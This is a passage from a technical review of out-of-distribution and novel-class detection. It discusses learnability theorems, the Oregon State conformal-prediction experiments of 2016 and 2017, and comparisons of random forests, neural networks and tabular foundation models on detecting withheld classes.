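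Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. For fully connected networks, and for rules that apply a threshold to softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour pictures has about 7,400 digits, so the theorem offers little assurance for a training set of realistic size. The family of rules must also be very large. With one known class and finitely many inputs, it must contain every possible rule except perhaps the one that rejects everything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also covers this condition.

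Fang and colleagues' positive results depend on additional assumptions. If a minimum distance separates known from novel inputs and the input space is closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit, provided that the known classes are learnable. If there are finitely many possible known distributions in a bounded space, detection is learnable exactly when each known distribution has one rule that is nearly optimal for every novel distribution that could accompany it. For a dog-breed classifier, the same rule would have to work for foxes, cats and furniture. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal algorithm. They consider it an open question whether detection is learnable for novel inputs that are close to the known classes, because the known and novel distributions may overlap in some of these tests.

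In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that Fang and colleagues' standard is stricter than it needs to be. It requires a single rate that holds for all distributions, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. They also consider a non-uniform version, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. They ignore class labels and ask only whether an input is known or novel.

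| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between known and novel inputs | Yes | If known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and known or novel inputs have a smooth density | Yes | If known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and known inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
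| The same, and known inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If every novel input is at least a known distance from all known inputs, the detector can draw a ball of that radius around each training example and abstain outside the balls. No novel input can fall inside a ball, and the balls cover more of the known inputs as examples accumulate. If the known inputs occupy a convex region, the detector accepts the convex hull of the training examples. This can fail if most known inputs lie on the curved boundary of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample touches that boundary only at the sampled points. Requiring the distribution of known inputs to have a density rules this out.

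Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family contains a perfect rule and is simple enough for ordinary classification. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except a single number. The family is extremely simple, but a learner cannot tell from a finite sample of accepted numbers which number is excluded.

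They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties such as a clear separation between classes. This is plausible for far inputs, but less so for a withheld class. If huskies were the withheld class, the developer would have to know the minimum distance between huskies and the other breeds before seeing a husky, and that distance would have to exist in the detector's features. When Li and colleagues used dogs as the novel class, the dogs' features overlapped with those of cats. For a detector that uses only these features, the classes overlap even though no picture of a dog is also a picture of a cat. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites both sets of theorems as evidence that detection is learnable only under restrictive conditions, and adds that no single method appears to excel on both near and far inputs.

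### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object more broadly that neither a confidence score nor a feature distance is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. They argue that better scores or larger models cannot remove this mismatch.

A classifier can model the density of the known inputs, p(x), and abstain where it is low. Li and colleagues argue that p(x) alone does not determine the probability of novelty, which depends on the ratio p(x | novel)/p(x). In their illustration, known and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. A density model correctly centred at 0 assigns lower density to inputs farther from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger values and reaches 0.92, but only because the novel inputs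 happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while that of the correct model would still be 0.86. The example illustrates why some assumption about the novel inputs is unavoidable, but also why an accurate density model can be a sensible choice when nobody knows in which direction they lie.

Adding a class for "anything else" addresses the mismatch directly, but its success depends on the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

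Li and colleagues' strongest claim, that detection from a classifier trained only on known classes is "fundamentally flawed", is about what such a classifier can guarantee. Detection can still succeed, and they acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves it. The familiarity hypothesis accounts for both observations, since a score based on missing features can be useful without measuring novelty itself, and more classes provide more features that can be missing. The two views differ mainly in emphasis. The hypothesis suggests that learning better features would help, while Li and colleagues found that larger models gained distinguishing features extremely slowly on ImageNet-OOD.

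Balachandran describes the corrected memo test as complementary to this criticism, which applies even to benchmarks without such errors. On a different set of tests, Balachandran also measured the same kind of gap between detectors that had no access to novel examples and an oracle that did.

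## The Oregon State experiments of 2016 and 2017

Dietterich's group encountered the problem of unseen classes years before most of this theory existed. It presented its tests of conformal prediction in two talks. Alan Fern, Dietterich's colleague at Oregon State University, gave the first on 27 May 2016 at the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's programme, *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, lists the talk as "Toward Recognizing and Explaining Uncertainty". Dietterich gave the second on 5 January 2017 at a workshop for Future of Life Institute grant recipients, as Conn records in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017).

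The project aimed to build systems that "know what they know", a phrase Fern and Dietterich take from a 2008 paper by Li, Littman and Walsh. Such a system would offer guarantees on its predictions and could abstain or return several labels when uncertain. It would have to do this both in closed worlds and in open ones, where novel classes are "unknown unknowns". Fern and Dietterich also wanted systems to explain why they abstained, so that people could investigate the anomaly or correct the system.

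Conformal prediction was a natural starting point because it had a guarantee for known classes. However, Fern and Dietterich knew of very few experiments with it, and those rarely measured ambiguity. Most used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which in the researchers' experience often gave large prediction sets. They therefore asked how the ambiguity score changes with the amount of training data when every class is known, and what a conformal predictor does with a novel class.

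### Tests with known classes only

For random forests, the team used four public data sets, which it described as follows:

| Data set | What it records | Examples | Labels | Class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Heart recordings | 452 | 13 | Very unequal |
| Cardiotocography | Fetal heart rate and contractions | 2,126 | 10 | Balanced |
| Image Segmentation | Small patches of outdoor photographs | 2,310 | 8 | Balanced |
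| Iris | Measurements of iris flowers | 150 | 3 | Balanced |

For the Arrhythmia data set, Fern and Dietterich set an accuracy constraint of 95 percent and plotted accuracy and ambiguity against the number of examples. They described the other data sets as "qualitatively similar". They also plotted ambiguity against the accuracy constraint for all four data sets. With a small amount of data, the forests came close to zero ambiguity, which Fern and Dietterich called "ideal behavior". This description is fair when every class is known, because the correct output is then a single label.

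A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also came close to zero as the constraint and the number of calibration examples varied. The main difference was that the network "very rarely abstains" compared with the forest. The nonconformity scores alone could produce this difference, because the network's ratio score rules out empty sets above a certain error rate and the forest's vote shares do not.

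### Withheld labels and game sprites

For the open-world tests, the team withheld one label from each forest's training set and then gave the forest examples with that label. They tested the CIFAR-10 network on sprites from the computer game Nethack, which are small pictures of monsters and objects. In both tests, the only reasonable output was the empty set, because none of the labels the classifier had learned applied.

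Fern and Dietterich reported that "in all but one case there was practically no abstention". They annotated most of the curves with "Confident in single label". On the slide for Arrhythmia and Cardiotocography, one annotation instead reads "Abstains = Knows what it knows", so the exception was probably one of these two data sets.

The slides also contain a labelling error. Two of the four open-world plots for forests are titled "Cardiotocography", and none is titled "Iris". The second "Cardiotocography" plot probably shows Iris, because it is in the position that Iris has in the closed-world slides, beside Image Segmentation.

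A progress report from September 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), is more negative than the slides. Kumar published it for the Future of Life Institute, which had recommended $200,000 for the project. According to the report, as the training data grew, the forests became very confident that novel examples belonged to a known class, and the results were "terrible". The team saw "a similar effect" for the network with the Nethack sprites. The report does not mention the exception.

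### Digits and mushrooms

By January 2017, Fern and colleagues had run two more tests. They trained a forest on handwritten digits, holding out some classes to serve as novel ones. The mean ambiguity score on the novel digits was "less than zero, but far from perfect". Only an empty set has a negative score, so the forest must have abstained on some of these digits.

They also trained AlexNet, a convolutional network design from 2012, on four classes (cat, dog, fictional animal and string bean), with mushroom as the novel class. The slides show the ambiguity score plotted against the number of training examples, without commentary. Their general conclusion, a page later, is that standard conformal prediction "is not able to reliably detect unknown unknowns".

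The mushroom test resembles withholding a class more closely than the sprite test does. A mushroom is an ordinary object, like a string bean, whereas a game sprite differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in its colours, its outlines and how it was made. But training on only four broad classes is unlikely to teach a network what distinguishes a mushroom from all of them. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich said more generally that supervised deep learning "only learns features sufficient to separate the known classes".

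### What the results can support

The team presented its results as curves, without a table of values. The progress report mentions a paper in preparation for AAAI 2017, a large AI conference. That paper might have included the numbers, but it probably never appeared. *Publications by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists one paper from that conference, on algorithms for planning under uncertainty, and none of its titles from 2016 to 2018 mentions conformal prediction. In 2018 and 2022, the group published papers on detecting novel categories, but they concern a different method.

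The missing numbers matter because the ambiguity score has a different minimum in each test. The team's formula counts only the classes in the training data, so withholding a label also changes the denominator. The next table gives the mean score for a predictor that abstains on every novel input, assuming that the team withheld one digit and the mislabelled plot shows Iris.

| Test | Known classes | Mean score with complete abstention |
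|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | −1.000 |
| AlexNet, mushrooms | 4 | −0.333 |
| Image Segmentation | 7 | −0.167 |
| Cardiotocography | 9 | −0.125 |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | −0.125 |
| CIFAR-10, sprites | 10 | −0.111 |
| Arrhythmia | 12 | −0.091 |

A curve at −0.09 would therefore mean almost complete abstention on Arrhythmia and very little on Iris. "Less than zero" for the digits covers an even wider range of outcomes, including a mean of −0.006. A forest gets that mean if 5 percent of its sets are empty and the rest have one label each, and a 95 percent constraint allows that many empty sets even for known digits. "Far from perfect" rules out a mean near −0.125, but it does not show whether the forest abstained more often on novel digits than on known ones.

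A mean near zero also doesn't prove that a forest was confident in single labels, since empty sets and larger sets can cancel out. Fern and Dietterich had the individual sets and presumably checked, but reporting the share of empty sets would have let readers check too.

Another weakness is that only one label was withheld from each data set, and a different label might have been much easier or harder to detect. This is most serious for Arrhythmia, where the classes differ greatly in size. If the withheld label was rare, the mean comes from only a handful of recordings, and if it was the most common one, the forest had to learn 12 classes from the small number of recordings left.

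The experiments are a poor basis for comparing forests with networks. The 2016 experiments tested the forests on tables of measurements, with a withheld class as the novelty and vote shares as the score. They tested the network on images, with unrelated inputs as the novelty and a ratio of outputs as the score. A difference in abstention could come from any of these, and a similarity could be a coincidence. The 2017 tests used more similar kinds of novelty, but the digits and the mushrooms still came from different collections with different numbers of classes.

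These flaws weaken the main conclusion less. A few clear failures on reasonable tests are enough to show that a method is unreliable, and the team found failures on several data sets and with two kinds of classifier. The design is also easy to repeat. *Conformalized semi-supervised random forest for classification and abnormality detection* (2023) includes a very similar method as a baseline, which uses a random forest's estimated probabilities and a separate conformal threshold for each class. One of the paper's simulations has two known classes, a novel component that appears only in the test data, and ten features, eight of which are noise.

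The conclusion depends on the accuracy constraint. In the slides where the team named a value, it used 95 percent, which allows a conformal predictor to return an empty set for only about one known input in 20. A predictor can fail to abstain under this limit and still rank most novel inputs as stranger than most known ones. In the astronomy experiment by Sasli and colleagues, for example, empty sets became common on novel objects only when the constraint fell to 80 percent. The Oregon State slides show how ambiguity varies with the constraint for known classes, but not for novel ones.

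### Why more data might make things worse

A forest can become more wrong about novel classes as it learns more about the known ones. Extra training data has two opposing effects.

First, the trees agree more. With few examples, the trees' random draws from the training set can lead to quite different splits, so they may vote for different classes on an unfamiliar input. With many examples, the trees find much the same boundaries between the known classes, so they tend to vote together, even on inputs far from the training data.

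The second effect is that the threshold becomes stricter. As the forest improves, the correct labels of the calibration examples get more votes, so their nonconformity scores fall, and so does the threshold. A label then needs a larger vote share to enter a prediction set, which should lead to more empty sets.

The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a forest of 100 trees knows four dog breeds and gets a picture of a fox. These invented numbers show how its response might develop:

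| Training data | Threshold | Votes a label needs | Votes for the fox | Prediction set | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.75 | 25 | Husky 45, retriever 30 | {husky, retriever} | 0.33 |
| More | 0.50 | 50 | Husky 75 | {husky} | 0 |
| Much, votes keep pace | 0.15 | 85 | Husky 92 | {husky} | 0 |
| Much, votes fall behind | 0.15 | 85 | Husky 78 | Empty | −0.33 |

In the last row, the forest is much more confident about the fox than it was at the start, but it still abstains because its confidence about real dogs has grown even more. Greater confidence in a wrong label therefore can't explain the Oregon State result unless the votes for novel inputs also kept pace with the votes for known ones. Under a 95 percent constraint, "practically no abstention" means that for almost every novel input, some known class received at least the vote share that the correct label reaches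 in about 95 percent of calibration examples.

The Iris data show how that can happen. The three species are setosa, with petals 1.0 to 1.9 centimetres long, versicolor, with petals of 3.0 to 5.1, and virginica, with petals of 4.5 to 6.9. If virginica is the withheld class, a tree that splits on petal length will place the split somewhere between 1.9 and 3.0 centimetres. Every virginica flower falls on the versicolor side, and more training data only moves the split around within that gap. Trees that use the sepals may disagree, but most of the forest will vote for versicolor with the same unanimity that it shows for real versicolor flowers. (It isn't known which species the team withheld.)

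Part of the trend may also have a less interesting explanation. In the first two rows of the table, the ambiguity score falls from 0.33 to zero because the set loses a label, which also happens with known inputs as a forest improves. A forest that moves from two wrong labels to one has become more confident, but it was not abstaining before. It is unclear from the progress report's summary whether the forests started with large sets or empty ones. Only empty starting sets would mean that the extra data destroyed an ability to abstain.

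For the CIFAR-10 network, the evidence is weaker still. The slide with the sprite results plots ambiguity against the number of calibration examples, which affect only the threshold and not the network's outputs. Under the standard rule with a 95 percent constraint, a predictor with fewer than 19 calibration examples must return every label for every input. With 19, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and with more, it tends towards the 95th percentile. The slides use a slightly simpler rule, but a small calibration set still gives a threshold near the highest score. Prediction sets therefore tend to shrink as calibration examples are added, whatever the network has learned. If the "similar effect" in Kumar refers to this curve, it is not evidence that more training data makes a network more confident about novel classes.

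Dietterich, however, described later experiments on neural networks by Vaze, Han and colleagues in which a more carefully trained classifier was also better at detecting novel classes. They kept the ordinary training loss but added techniques such as varied versions of the training images and a better learning-rate schedule, and used the largest logit as the score. The experiments tested better training, not more data, and measured AUROC, which reflects ranking instead of abstention at one threshold. Still, better training and more data both make a classifier more accurate, so greater accuracy does not by itself make novel classes harder to detect. The evidence that more data makes detection worse is strongest for the forests that the Oregon State team tested.

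The team found a loosely related pattern in anomaly detectors, which look for unusual inputs without using class labels. The detectors' performance rose quickly, with samples of only 500 to 2,000 points, and then began to decline. The team had a theory, published in 2016, to explain the fast rise, but was still studying the decline.

### The proposal to screen inputs first

Fern and Dietterich concluded in 2016 that standard conformal prediction "on its own is not sufficient for open worlds" and that its theory does not address them. The theorem in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* has since addressed one such case, new labels in exchangeable data, but it bounds coverage and does not make the predictor abstain.

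The scores in these experiments compare the known classes with one another, but conformal prediction also works with scores that do not. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) estimates p(x|y), the density of inputs within each class, and keeps a label only if the density at the new input is above that label's threshold. An input that resembles none of the classes then gets an empty set. The failure at Oregon State therefore came at least partly from the choice of score.

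MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) quotes the grant proposal, in which the team already planned to extend conformal prediction with nonconformity scores from anomaly detectors. The 2016 talk proposed either finding new training algorithms that make predictors abstain reliably on novel classes, or putting an anomaly detector in front of the predictor to pass it normal inputs and send anomalous ones to a separate handler.

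The 2017 version of this design has two stages:

1. A conformal predictor with the labels "known" and "unknown" uses an anomaly score to judge the input. Unless its prediction set is exactly {known}, the system raises an alarm.
2. A standard conformal predictor then chooses among the known classes. If its set contains exactly one label, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

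The second stage catches ambiguous inputs, so the first only has to catch novel ones. A fox with 92 percent of its votes for "husky" would no longer pass automatically, because the detector would first compare it with the training data as a whole.

The team compared eight algorithms on 25,685 test sets to choose a detector. It built the sets from public data by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous, and by varying how rare the anomalies were, how tightly they clustered, how deeply they lay among the normal points and how many irrelevant features there were. Isolation forest performed slightly better than the others. It splits the data at random until each point is alone, and treats points that need few splits as anomalies. Two methods that fit a boundary around the normal data, the one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, did surprisingly badly.

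Success on such data does not necessarily carry over to images. Dietterich later reported a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 80 of them known and 20 novel. Isolation forest, applied to the network's features, had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The maximum softmax probability reached 0.67 and the largest logit 0.72. The network's features are probably the weak point, as with other distance scores. A detector for data like Iris or Arrhythmia can use the original measurements instead.

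This part of the 2016 slides ends with two questions, "How to select anomaly threshold?" and "Can we provide any guarantees in open worlds?" Calibration examples from known classes can limit false alarms but not the share of novel inputs that go undetected. The team did not publish a guarantee for that share until 2018.

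## Forests and neural networks compared on the same data

The Oregon State team tested its forests and its convolutional networks on different data and with different nonconformity scores, so its results cannot show which kind of model abstains better. A fair comparison would train both on the same examples, withhold the same class from both and compute the same score from their outputs. It would also control for differences in features, because a convolutional network learns its features from pixels while a forest usually gets a table of measurements. Published comparisons meet some of these conditions but seldom all. No published study appears to directly compare an unmodified forest with a convolutional network on a withheld class.

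### Far inputs in a plane

The most closely matched comparison is in Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, an early version of *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*. The researchers generated five data sets in a plane, each with two classes of 5,000 points, inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. They trained a forest of 500 trees, which they grew until every leaf held a single class, and a neural network with four hidden layers of ten nodes. The network was fully connected, with no convolution. Far inputs came from the frame between the training square and a larger square that runs from −5 to 5. The AUROC values were:

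| Data set | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in opposite corners | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Spirals | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Concentric circles | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Sine waves | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Polynomial curves | 0.82 | 0.08 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that novel inputs tend to get higher confidence than known ones. On the circles, the network is more confident about a random far point than a random known point 98 times in 100. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.98, but a developer would have to know beforehand that the ranking is backwards. The same reversal would lower the forest's AUROC on the sine waves from 0.86 to 0.14.

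The forest's lead fits extrapolation theory, which predicts that a forest's vote shares stop changing beyond the last split while a ReLU network's confidence keeps rising. Many known points, meanwhile, lie near the border between the two classes, where an accurate classifier has low confidence. The forest probably fails on the circles because the outer circle belongs to one class, so most trees assign everything beyond it to that class and the votes are nearly unanimous.

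The design also favors forests. If the far points are spread evenly over the frame, seven in eight lie outside a square twice as wide as the training square, far enough from the training data for the network's confidence to grow. A withheld class usually lies among the known ones, but these simulations include no such class.

Despite the forests' better ranking, both models' average confidence stayed close to 1 on far inputs, according to Dey and colleagues. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known points, the forests accepted 64 to 83 percent of far points and the networks 79 to 97 percent. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng and Pasquali, 2024) also describes the standard forest as unable to identify samples from new classes without modification.

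The exact figures may be unreliable, because the network's acceptance rate and AUROC contradict each other on two data sets, the circles and the polynomial curves. On the circles, the network reportedly accepted 87 percent of far points, so it rejected 13 percent. Each rejected point must score as more unusual than at least 95 percent of known points, so these points alone would put the AUROC at 0.12 or higher, but the reported value is 0.02. The two measures may summarise different sets of runs. The forest's AUROC is much higher than the network's on most of the data sets, so the direction of the result is more reliable than any single figure.

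The researchers also tested 150 people online, excluding 24 who failed attention checks or skipped too many trials, which left 126. In each of 100 trials, participants saw 100 points from the spirals or the corner clusters, plus a test point that could lie well outside them, and estimated their confidence about its class. Far from the displayed points, the average estimate was close to 0.5. A forest and a network with a single hidden layer were much more confident there.

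This suggests that people are less sure about points farther from the examples, but the average would also be 0.5 if half the participants were certain of one class and half were certain of the other. The published curve covers only positions along one line through the spirals. Participants reported a degree of confidence, so they could not answer that a point belonged to neither class.

### Real tables and images

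The June 2025 version adds real data. For tabular data, Dey and colleagues tested forests of 500 trees and fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each on OpenML-CC18, a public suite of classification tasks. They measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches the true probabilities. Far from all the training data, they consider the right confidence in a class to be its overall frequency, such as 0.5 for each of two equally common classes.

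A badly calibrated classifier can still detect novel inputs well. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.99 on every known input and 0.95 on every input far from the training data. It is badly calibrated on the far inputs, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly. The tests on tabular data measure overconfidence, so they do not show whether forests or networks are better at separating novel inputs from known ones.

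AUROC and FPR@95 appear only for images, and only for networks. The image tests used a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. For each known data set, the researchers tried three kinds of novel input, namely two other image collections and random noise. The unmodified networks gave these results:

| Known data | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | FPR@95 |
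|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 0.85–0.88 | 10–17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 0.89–0.98 | 6–41% |
| House numbers | 93.5% | 0.95–0.96 | 24–30% |

The CIFAR-10 network has the worst AUROC of the three, but a better FPR@95 than the house-number network on every test. With CIFAR-100 images as the novel inputs, it wrongly accepted only 13 percent of them, yet its AUROC was 0.88. Both can be true only if the accepted images ranked, on average, as more certain than most of the known ones, so no reasonable threshold would catch them.

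A forest trained on raw pixels would have been a weak baseline in these tests, because it has no built-in way to recognise the same pattern at different places in an image. Training it on the transformer's features would have made the comparison more informative.

### Why rejection curves cannot settle the question

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested their uncertainty measures by comparing a forest with a neural network on the same tables. The forest had 50 trees with a maximum depth of ten. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 32 nodes, and used DropConnect, which randomly removes connections on each pass. The researchers kept DropConnect active after training and ran each input through the network 50 times, so the passes formed an ensemble comparable to the trees.

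Shaker and Hüllermeier then plotted accuracy-rejection curves, which show a classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepts as it abstains on a growing share of the most uncertain ones. The curve rises if uncertainty is a good guide to error and stays flat if the classifier abstains at random. They published curves for two medical data sets, averaged over 100 random splits, and found very similar results on others. The curves rose for both models, with "no big differences" between them.

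Every test input in this experiment belonged to a known class, so the curves measure only how well each model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes on those classes. Suppose a forest and a network are each tested on 100 dogs of known breeds, and each abstains on the 20 it is most uncertain about and labels 76 of the other 80 correctly. Both have an accuracy of 95 percent at that point on the curve. Suppose the test set then gains 20 foxes and the thresholds stay the same. If the forest accepts 5 foxes and the network 18, the forest's accuracy falls to 76/85, or 89 percent, and the network's to 76/98, or 78 percent. The original curves would be the same if the forest had accepted 18 foxes and the network 5.

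Rejection worked well with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because overlapping classes and sparse data both cause errors on known classes. A novel class may not produce either kind of uncertainty, so rejection could miss it.

### Forests that read a network's features

Applied studies do withhold classes from training, but they tend to combine the two kinds of model. *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues, 2021) uses a convolutional network to extract features from traffic scenarios for self-driving cars and a forest to classify them. It identifies unknown scenarios from the pattern of votes across the trees, which holds more information than the winning class's vote share.

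Goodwin, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2021), in *Mosquito species identification using convolutional neural networks with a multitiered ensemble model*, tested such a combination on their own collection of 12,977 photographs of 2,696 mosquitoes from 67 species. Most of the mosquitoes were wild-caught, and many had lost legs or scales in the traps. In each round, 16 species were treated as known. Two convolutional networks extracted features from the photographs. Each had its own forest of 200 trees, support vector machine (which fits a boundary between two groups) and further neural network. These classifiers used the features to decide whether a specimen belonged to a known species.

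The researchers trained the second group on known species and on many others labelled only as unknown. They kept a third set of species out of all training, so only these are strictly novel classes. The main measure was macro F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the unknown group, with each species given equal weight.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on softmax probability | 61.8% | 87.4% | 72.4% |
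| Forest on network features | 83.8% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Support vector machine on network features | 82.9% | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| Neural network on network features | 87.3% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Average of all six classifiers | 88.6% | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Full method | 94.1% | 79.7% | 86.2% |

The forest scored ten points higher than the softmax threshold, but replacing it with a support vector machine or a neural network on the same features changed the score by less than one point. Each score varied by about four points between rounds, so the choice of model hardly mattered once the features and training examples were fixed.

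Two other differences can explain the gap. The classifiers on top were trained on examples of unknown species, which the softmax threshold did not use. The methods also abstained at different rates. Their precision and recall imply that the softmax threshold rejected about 9 percent of photographs of known species and the forest about 18 percent. If the softmax threshold had been set to reject more photographs of known species, it would also have detected more unknown species, but a single F1 score cannot show how many.

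The full method adds a final step that classifies doubtful cases again, usually as unknown. This raised recall but slightly lowered F1, and Goodwin and colleagues prefer it because entomologists are trained to give only confident identifications. However, the full method accepted only 75.8 percent of photographs of known species, averaged over species.

Only about a quarter of the "unknown" test photographs came from species absent from all training. Averaged by species, the full method rejected 97.3 percent of photographs from the species added to train the second group and 88.7 percent from the novel species. Weighted by photograph, the figure for novel species was 80.8 percent and varied by about 20 points between rounds, so the result depended heavily on which species were missing. The scores in the table mix all these groups and probably overstate how well each method would do on a new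 species.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the model by training a forest and an ordinary final layer on the same convolutional features, using only known species, and applying the same score to both. Neither of these applied studies was designed to do that.

### A convolutional network against nearest neighbours

Convolution also works on data other than images. In *Bacterial species identification using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry and machine learning techniques*, Mortier, Wieme and colleagues (2021) trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to classify mass spectra, which record the masses of the proteins in a bacterial sample and are characteristic of its species. They divided each spectrum into narrow intervals of mass, and the network's filters slid along the mass axis. The training data covered more than 1,000 species.

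The researchers also trained a forest, but only to identify known species. They left it out of the test with novel species because of the computation needed to train it, so the closest alternative to the network in that test is a nearest-neighbour classifier. For both, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction of an ensemble of ten. The network's ensemble came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass.

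| Model | Accuracy on new strains of known species | AUROC on novel species |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 84.8% | 0.928 |
| Convolutional network | 82.0% | 0.988–0.9997 |
| Random forest | 77.2% | – |

The network's range covers four dropout rates, from 0.2 to 0.8, with the best result at 0.8. Mortier and colleagues compared these rates on the test data, so the best result is somewhat optimistic, but even the lowest result is well above the one for nearest neighbours.

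The network may have done better because of its features. When the researchers reduced its last hidden layer to two dimensions, the novel samples formed a clearly separate group, which they did not in the original spectra. Another possible cause is the use of entropy as the score. The entropy of a nearest-neighbour prediction depends on the neighbours' labels and not on their distance, so it is zero whenever the closest spectra all belong to one species, however far they are from the novel sample. Thresholding the distance itself might have worked much better. Mortier and colleagues mention commercial software that reports no match when even the nearest spectrum in its database is too dissimilar.

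The novel species were also quite different from the known ones. They belonged to three families absent from the training data, two of them yeasts rather than bacteria. In one respect the test was stricter than many, because the known and novel samples came from the same food-microbiology project. A difference in source, like the one that inflated scores on scanned documents, is therefore a less likely explanation.

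### The effect of the score on tables

*Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) provides a rare comparison of forests with several kinds of neural network. The models classify computer traffic as normal or as one of several attacks, and the paper tests them on traffic from outside the training distribution. It reports decent detection from a forest that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and poor detection from standard networks. Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, also did well, and one of them had the highest AUROC overall.

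The results from the Bayesian networks suggest that much of the difference between the forest and the standard network came from how they measured uncertainty. Comparing only those two would have made the difference look like an advantage for trees. The study contrasts standard networks with uncertainty-aware ones, so it provides no evidence about convolution in particular.

By late 2026, the strongest models for tables included in-context foundation models, a newer type that is pretrained once. Such a model takes a new table's labelled rows together with the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels without further training. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, tested how well these models detect a withheld class. They assembled 14 tables whose rows belong to entities, such as people, or to periods of time, and withheld from each table the smallest class with at least 30 rows.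 Every test row, whether its class was known or withheld, came from an entity or period absent from the labelled rows.

The next table gives their average results for TabPFN v2, one of these models, and for other detectors. The last column uses a random split, in which the known test rows come from entities that also appear in the training data.

| Score | AUROC, new entities | FPR@95, new entities | AUROC, random split |
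|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN maximum probability | 0.566 | 68.1% | 0.676 |
| TabPFN energy | 0.580 | 68.4% | 0.677 |
| Isolation forest | 0.705 | 65.4% | 0.713 |
| Distance to nearest rows | 0.742 | 59.1% | 0.786 |
| Combined score by Wu and colleagues | 0.818 | 50.3% | 0.865 |

A simple distance between table rows detected withheld classes far better than a leading model's confidence did. On four of the 14 tables, the AUROC of the maximum probability was between 0.13 and 0.24, so the model was much more confident about the withheld class than about known ones. Dey and colleagues had found this reversed ranking in simulations with inputs far from the training data, and it also occurred here with real withheld classes.

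Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict labels may discard the features that distinguish an unknown class, while a distance computed on the original columns still uses them. But confidence was the best of the 17 detectors on two of the tables, and removing it from the combined score lowered the average AUROC by 3.3 points.

The study includes one comparison between trees and a trained network. When known test rows came from new entities instead of familiar ones, the AUROC of the maximum probability fell by 5.1 points for CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees built one after another, and by 2.1 points for TabM, a neural network for tables. The three foundation models lost 8.5 to 9.2 points. CatBoost was therefore more sensitive to new entities than TabM, but the size of the drop doesn't show which model detected the withheld class better to begin with. The comparison doesn't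 include a random forest classifier or a convolutional network.

### New classes, new people and new places

TabPFN's confidence can fall further for new entities than for a missing class. In one table of gesture phases, its median confidence was 0.98 on known gestures by familiar people, 0.51 on known gestures by new people, and 0.76 on the withheld gesture. A threshold low enough to accept most known gestures by new people would therefore also accept most examples of the withheld gesture. The distance between rows worked well on this table, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.177 for confidence, but on other tables distances also flagged many new entities.

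Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether a wide range of uncertainty measures could identify patients in electronic health records who came from groups unlike those in the training data. Almost none did so convincingly. This is a serious failure for a hospital that wants a warning about unfamiliar patients. It is weaker evidence about novel classes, because a patient from a new group may still have one of the known outcomes, so it may be correct to label that patient rather than abstain.

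Results also depend on which class is withheld. When Wu and colleagues withheld the second-smallest class of each table instead of the smallest, the average AUROC of their combined score fell from 0.818 to 0.689. A nearest-neighbour score that they had tuned to tolerate new entities fell from 0.744 to 0.641. Both drops exceed 0.10 and are larger than the difference between the two methods in either test. A forest and a network tested on different withheld classes could therefore differ by 0.10 because of the choice of class alone.

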